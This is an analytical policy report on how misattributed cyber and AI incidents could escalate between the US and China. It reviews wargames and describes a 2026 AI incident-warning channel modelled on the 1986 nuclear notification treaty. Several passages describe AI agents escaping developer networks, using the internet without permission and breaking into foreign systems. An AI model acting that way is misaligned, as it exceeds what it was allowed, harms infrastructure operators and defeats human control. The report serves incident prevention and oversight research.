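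Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, how Washington should respond to an attack in Somalia that had caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. They randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor.

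About 41 per cent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5 per cent after an armed attack. Part of this gap arises because few of the available responses were stronger than an armed attack, so even random answers would have produced more escalation after a cyberattack. Sukin and Hedgecock found a larger gap than this would explain. They also found that cadets were less likely to choose the strongest response, a physical attack on a state, after a cyberattack than after an armed one.

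Still, a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to answer it with physical force, usually against the insurgents. That casts doubt on the idea that cyber conflicts stay in cyberspace.

One part of this experiment comes close to testing misattribution. The 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no stated sponsor had to guess whether a state was behind them. More than half named one, including 44 who chose Iran and 29 who chose China, although the text mentioned neither. But only 8 per cent wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72 per cent wanted to retaliate against the insurgents. This restraint may not carry over to an incident caused by an anonymous AI agent, because there might be no insurgent group to retaliate against.

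**Wargames about nuclear command.** *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Of the players, 71 per cent were American. Each team played the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. The researchers randomly decided whether a team could disable the rival's nuclear command system by hacking it, and whether the rival could do the same to the team's. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

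| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Could hack the rival; own system safe | 41% | 21% |
| Could hack the rival; own system vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Could not hack the rival; own system vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| Could not hack the rival; own system safe | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 per cent of all teams did in the second. Teams that knew their own command system was vulnerable did not rush to fire before they lost control of it. Many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious, partly because they were unsure whether their weapons would work. This is evidence against a simple version of the fear Schelling described.

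Confidence was more dangerous, as teams that could hack the rival often also planned air or missile strikes on its nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without such a hacking tool included one in their plans anyway.

**Threats before an attack.** Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, report on Tantalus, a wargame that 1,090 people played in 394 games. Players chose an action, received threats from other players, and could then change their choice. A threat was as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a conventional one, although players made threats less often when they expected a cyberattack. Booth and Reddie conclude that cyber operations may cause less escalation than people once feared. But if China were not behind an attack, threatening it would not stop the attack and might convince Beijing that Washington wanted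 a war.

### Faster crises and AI agents

Available evidence suggests Washington is unlikely to use military force over a wrongly attributed cyberattack that killed nobody, if relations are otherwise calm. The evidence is much weaker for a crisis over Taiwan. Buchanan and Cunningham note in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that there had been no military crisis between great powers in the previous two decades, and that surveys and simulations with American participants cannot easily reproduce one. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns policymakers not to rely on hacking as a way out of a crisis, because nobody has tried it in a military confrontation between two nuclear-armed equals.

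In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis explain why results from calm periods may be misleading. They argue that hacking usually relieves pressure by giving leaders a non-lethal way to respond. This effect can change quickly when relations deteriorate. During a Chinese exercise near Taiwan, an intrusion that Washington would ordinarily answer with sanctions could look like the start of a war.

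The studies also provide little evidence about incidents that unfold at machine speed. Schneider's teams had about three hours for both scenarios and knew who their rival was. The West Point cadets did not have to decide whether software had acted on its own. RAND's 2025 "Robot Insurgency" exercise tested this more directly, and participants who suspected China were more willing to treat an unexplained AI attack as an act of war. But RAND did not run a comparison with human hackers causing the same damage, so the exercise cannot show how much the use of AI affected participants' responses. In *AI Arms and Influence*, language models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, which would matter most if governments let AI systems choose the response.

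Evidence about attacks on nuclear command systems is even scarcer. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a researcher says that there is little data on cyber and nuclear operations together, so the work has to draw on what people know about cyber operations alone, and warns that comparisons with Pearl Harbor have led people to focus on worst cases or unlikely events. Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists hacking a nuclear command system among the acts whose seriousness is uncertain. Two governments could therefore disagree about how serious the same intrusion was.

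In the most worrying result from Schneider's wargame, some teams with vulnerable command systems planned to automate nuclear launches or let junior commanders order them, so that a rival could not prevent retaliation by hacking the leadership's network. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. If a runaway AI agent had disabled that system, the commanders would have had orders to launch at a country that was not responsible.

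## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line that would let a government whose AI agent has escaped warn the victim before the victim blames anyone. Each government announced the agreement in a single sentence that leaves almost every practical detail open.

### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside six months earlier. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. About three weeks later Ruhl called for a hotline for AI incidents. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks while Biden was president.

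In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American group that favours a restrained foreign policy, calls this emphasis "a modest but significant entry point" for wider arms-control talks. The statement did not cover conventional weapons or civilian AI, and it included no way to verify compliance.

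Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and others outside government. Elmgren and Koh write that he expected discussions within four to eight weeks.

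They took about four months. On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen.

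For the next few days the two governments described the result differently. Bessent said they had agreed on an emergency line. On 24 September a *New York Times* reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun to confirm this, and Guo suggested asking the department responsible, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same day, China's commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the hotline was still a concept, Huxiu reports.

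### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its fact sheet on Xi's visit late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
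| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. According to Huxiu, China's foreign ministry had said only that it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology. But superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, so an official who took the American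 text literally could decide that the channel does not cover a patrol boat's software or the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo.

Only the American deadline would have allowed an exchange in October. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also puts the next round in November. Both texts present the channel as one the governments had agreed to build, so neither government claimed it already worked.

On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether the arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. The reporter said Beijing had long favoured broad international cooperation on AI, while Washington wanted something limited to safety and warnings. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue.

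### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave more detail about the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Either government would be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary did not list the work on testing or human control.

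Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Trump told NBC News that both leaders thought some guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what that level was, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Trump*, 2026).

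The next day Bessent announced a further agreement, this one on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope in different ways. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but at others he mentioned only "major military actions" or the launch of a major operation. An air-defence battery that fired by itself would violate the broad version, while the narrow one would allow a commander to order an attack and then let autonomous weapons choose every target.

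Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention military decisions, so the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's word. If China did accept it, the promise could make an accident harder to explain, because a government whose drone had started a battle by itself would have to admit breaking the promise to explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue or describes the channel as operating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

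### A treaty written after Chernobyl

Governments have written rules for this kind of warning before. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radioactivity. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and adopted it on 26 September 1986. The United States and China are both parties to it.

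| Part of the design | 1986 Convention | AI incident channel, as described in public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A release of radioactive material, from listed kinds of facility or activity, that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety | A "serious" incident, with no definition |
| Who decides | The state responsible for the facility | Unknown |
| How fast | "Forthwith", with more details promptly | Swiftly, according to Bessent |
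| Who staffs it | Named contact points, available at all hours | Unknown |
| What a message contains | A list of items, including the time, the place and the assumed cause | Unknown |
| What the receiver must do | Nothing, but it may ask for more and the sender should answer promptly | Unknown |
| How companies feed in | Each state must report accidents at private facilities too, and arranges this at home | Unknown |

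The treaty is binding, but it has not ended secrecy. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French experts placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, and European scientists later judged it was probably Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident there, and no state gave notice of one.

The ruthenium gave other countries evidence outside Russia's control. An escaped AI agent may leave traces in a victim's network, but no monitoring station can track it back to the laboratory it came from. A government that stays silent about its agent therefore has a better chance of avoiding blame, and it has less reason to report the incident through a voluntary channel than under the nuclear treaty.

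The treaty allows states to report accidents with nuclear weapons but does not require it. The five recognised nuclear powers have said that they would report them. An AI channel could easily end up with the same gap, because governments are least willing to discuss military systems.

### What counts and who decides

On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the line. Huxiu lists examples from American coverage of Bessent's proposal: destruction caused by an out-of-control AI system, cases involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, leaked technology, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

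A high threshold keeps the line usable. Without one, officials would have to translate and assess about ten cases of AI misbehaviour a day, at the rate the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded in July 2026. Most would be minor, and officials might overlook a serious one.

Elmgren and Koh propose a definition with a similar aim. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system fails, somebody misuses or takes over the system, or it behaves unexpectedly, and the resulting danger to life or property requires an urgent, large-scale response. A slow decline in a model's performance would not qualify. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship would not qualify either, because officials stopped it before anyone was in danger.

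They would also use other mechanisms for clearly hostile acts that analysts have attributed to a state, and keep arguments about attribution off the line. This should stop the channel from becoming another place to trade accusations about hacking. But the rule works badly when an incident is misattributed. In the invented Guam case, Washington suspected the PLA, so under this rule it would have taken its complaint elsewhere, although the cause was the sort of accident the channel is for. It would be safer to let either government use the line whenever an AI system might be involved, whatever cause it suspects. The Soviet–American accidents agreement of 1971 did something similar by covering "unexplained" incidents.

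A threshold must also depend on facts that someone can observe at the time. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers will work only if it is clear what data each party has at each point. "An agent has left its developer's network and entered a foreign one" would be a better trigger than "an attack that no state ordered", because the victim cannot know that no state ordered the attack and the developer may not know that an attack has happened.

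The state where an AI incident happens will almost certainly decide whether it is serious enough to report, as under the nuclear treaty. This is probably the only practical arrangement, because if both governments had to agree, the sender would have to disclose the event to find out whether to disclose it. To limit abuse, the two sides could agree on examples beforehand and review doubtful cases afterwards. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* includes shared definitions and post-incident reviews among the tasks of a standing dialogue modeled partly on the maritime safety meetings.

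### How fast, and who answers

Existing reporting rules for AI companies are far too slow for a crisis. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In the Guam case, the American president ordered a cyber operation within the week.

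Most of the delay may come before anybody has something to report. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to match the break-in to OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had then taken two days to tell Washington, and Washington had told a foreign victim at once, the warning would have arrived on the eleventh day:

9 days to find the source + 2 days to report it = 11 days

An instant hotline could not have shortened the first nine, but an earlier trigger for reporting might have. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the internet without permission in May, about two months before the break-in. Requiring a report at that stage would have given warning in time, but it would also have produced many warnings about agents that never harmed anyone. One compromise is for the developer to tell its own government at the first sign of an escape, and for that government to warn the other only if the agent seems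 to have reached a foreign network.

No public statement names the people who will send and receive these warnings. Bessent has led for the United States, although Huxiu points out that the State Department would normally handle such a subject. He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, while the foreign ministry did not answer the question about the hotline.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests new models with the leading laboratories. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could take the lead. They favour the Cyberspace Administration partly because it could pass a warning to technical experts without first sending it to political leaders. Waiting for permission has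 delayed Chinese answers before, and this arrangement would shorten the wait if China's leaders had approved it in advance. Regular exchanges about minor matters would keep both offices in practice.

### What a warning would contain

Neither government has published a form for messages. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing ones, including the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which countries can share while keeping their own response policies. The nuclear treaty's list is also a useful model. The table applies that list to the Guam case, supposing the Chinese authorities had found out about the escape early.

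| What the 1986 Convention asks for | What Beijing could have told Washington |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agent left a test network in Hangzhou, and that it breaks into industrial control systems |
| The facility | The name of the company and of the AI model |
| The assumed or established cause | A failed test, with no sign so far of an order from any state body |
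| The amount and character of the release | How many copies are running, which addresses they use and which passwords they have |
| Where the release is likely to spread | The task that the agent is still pursuing, and the terminals it may try next |
| Protective measures | How to block the agent, and when engineers expect to stop it |

The forecast may be the most useful part. If Beijing had predicted the failure of the Japanese terminal, that failure would have supported the Chinese explanation instead of looking like a second attack, and the terminal's operator might have prevented it. The treaty also accepts an "assumed" cause, so a government can send the information it has and correct it later.

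Much less thought has gone into what the receiver should do. The security writer Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments, and no government would promise to believe what it reads there. A government could, however, promise to confirm receipt, search its own networks for the addresses in the message and pass the warning to its military commanders, none of which would stop it from defending itself.

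### How companies would feed in

Governments can share only what they know through the channel, and companies hold most of the relevant information. The July break-in at Hugging Face became public because the two companies announced it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude from the case that the United States needs stronger requirements to share such information. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes rules like those for nuclear power and aviation, under which developers would have to notify a government agency.

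On paper, Chinese companies have stricter duties. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company that offers generative AI to the public must act when it detects illegal content or misuse of its model, and "promptly" inform the authorities. Separate rules cover data and network security. But the generative AI rules mainly cover what a model produces for its users, so they might not require the Hangzhou company to report an agent that had escaped during a private test. Even if they did, the company could report the escape only after detecting it.

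American laboratories also share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its slides from May 2026 distinguish three activities: sharing information about weaknesses and threats, reporting incidents, and responding in real time, which happens between the people affected. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. An international channel will need something close to real-time response, because an officer in Beijing who receives a list of passwords may have a question that only an engineer in San Francisco can answer.

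### Warnings that reveal too much or deceive

A government that warns its rival reveals that a laboratory's controls have failed, and possibly how. It may also reveal what an unreleased model can do. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but fears that distrust could hold the two sides back. The sender can explain how to block the agent without revealing how it works. This makes a warning less risky to send, but an embarrassed government may still hope that nobody traces the agent.

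A government could also use the channel to lie. It might order a cyberattack and then report that an AI agent had escaped, much as it could ram a ship with a drone and then switch on the drone's distress lights. The report's credibility depends largely on when it arrives and whether it helps the victim.

Suppose that analysts would otherwise think it 60 per cent likely that China had ordered an attack. Half of innocent governments find out in time to send a warning that lets the victim stop the agent. Only 5 per cent of guilty ones do, because it would spoil their attack. In 100 such cases, 20 innocent governments and 3 guilty ones send the warning, so the chance of guilt falls to:

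3 ÷ (3 + 20) = 13 per cent

If the warning comes after the damage, a guilty government loses less by sending it. Suppose 30 per cent of guilty governments do so, along with the same half of innocent ones:

18 ÷ (18 + 20) = 47 per cent

These figures are invented, but they show why a late warning should earn the sender much less trust than a prompt one. A government that gives notice should still have to pay for the harm, as with drone accidents.

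### A Treasury line and the armed forces

Officials who work mainly on tariffs and investment negotiated the channel. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American naval base's network at night, a warning might reach the Treasury in minutes and the Pentagon hours later. In 1995, Russian officials had been notified of a Norwegian rocket launch, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

There are still good reasons to keep the line civilian. Beijing has repeatedly cut military contacts over Taiwan, and Elmgren and Koh expect military institutions to remain more vulnerable than civilian ones. They point to the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which is led by a diplomat with a senior military officer as deputy. A similar deputy could carry AI warnings to the Pentagon. Godek and Elmgren also want existing military channels to handle AI accidents in the physical world, such as a collision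 with a drone. The memorandum meant to improve those channels still appears to be unsigned.

Attaching AI to the trade talks may protect the channel when relations over Taiwan are bad, because both countries have a strong economic interest in continuing those talks. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the channel, and the future of the tariff truce was still undecided after Shenzhen.

### The limits each government has set

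Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, supports talks with China but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump took the same position on the day of the Shenzhen summit.

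A warning line between two governments is compatible with Kratsios's position, since it does not govern how either builds or regulates its models. But his position probably rules out an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can pass on nuclear warnings and ask every member about a radioactive cloud of unknown origin. Without such a body, each side will have to rely on what the other chooses to report.

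The main Chinese worry in Huxiu's commentary, which is not an official statement, is that Washington alone will decide what Beijing has to report and could then use the channel to pressure Beijing. This worry is plausible because the American examples of a reportable incident included "leaked technology", and on 8 September American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on those models' answers. Washington could therefore use the channel to demand explanations about copying, which would give Beijing reason to stop answering.

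Huxiu adds that neither side could check the other's reports. Inspectors and satellites can count missiles, but AI companies keep their models secret, and the two governments have no agreed list of incidents and no outside auditor. They could start with the few events that each would want to know about regardless of who caused them, such as an AI agent out of control in a power grid or hospital network. That would leave out most of what they accuse each other of, and neither would have to accept the other's definition of an attack.
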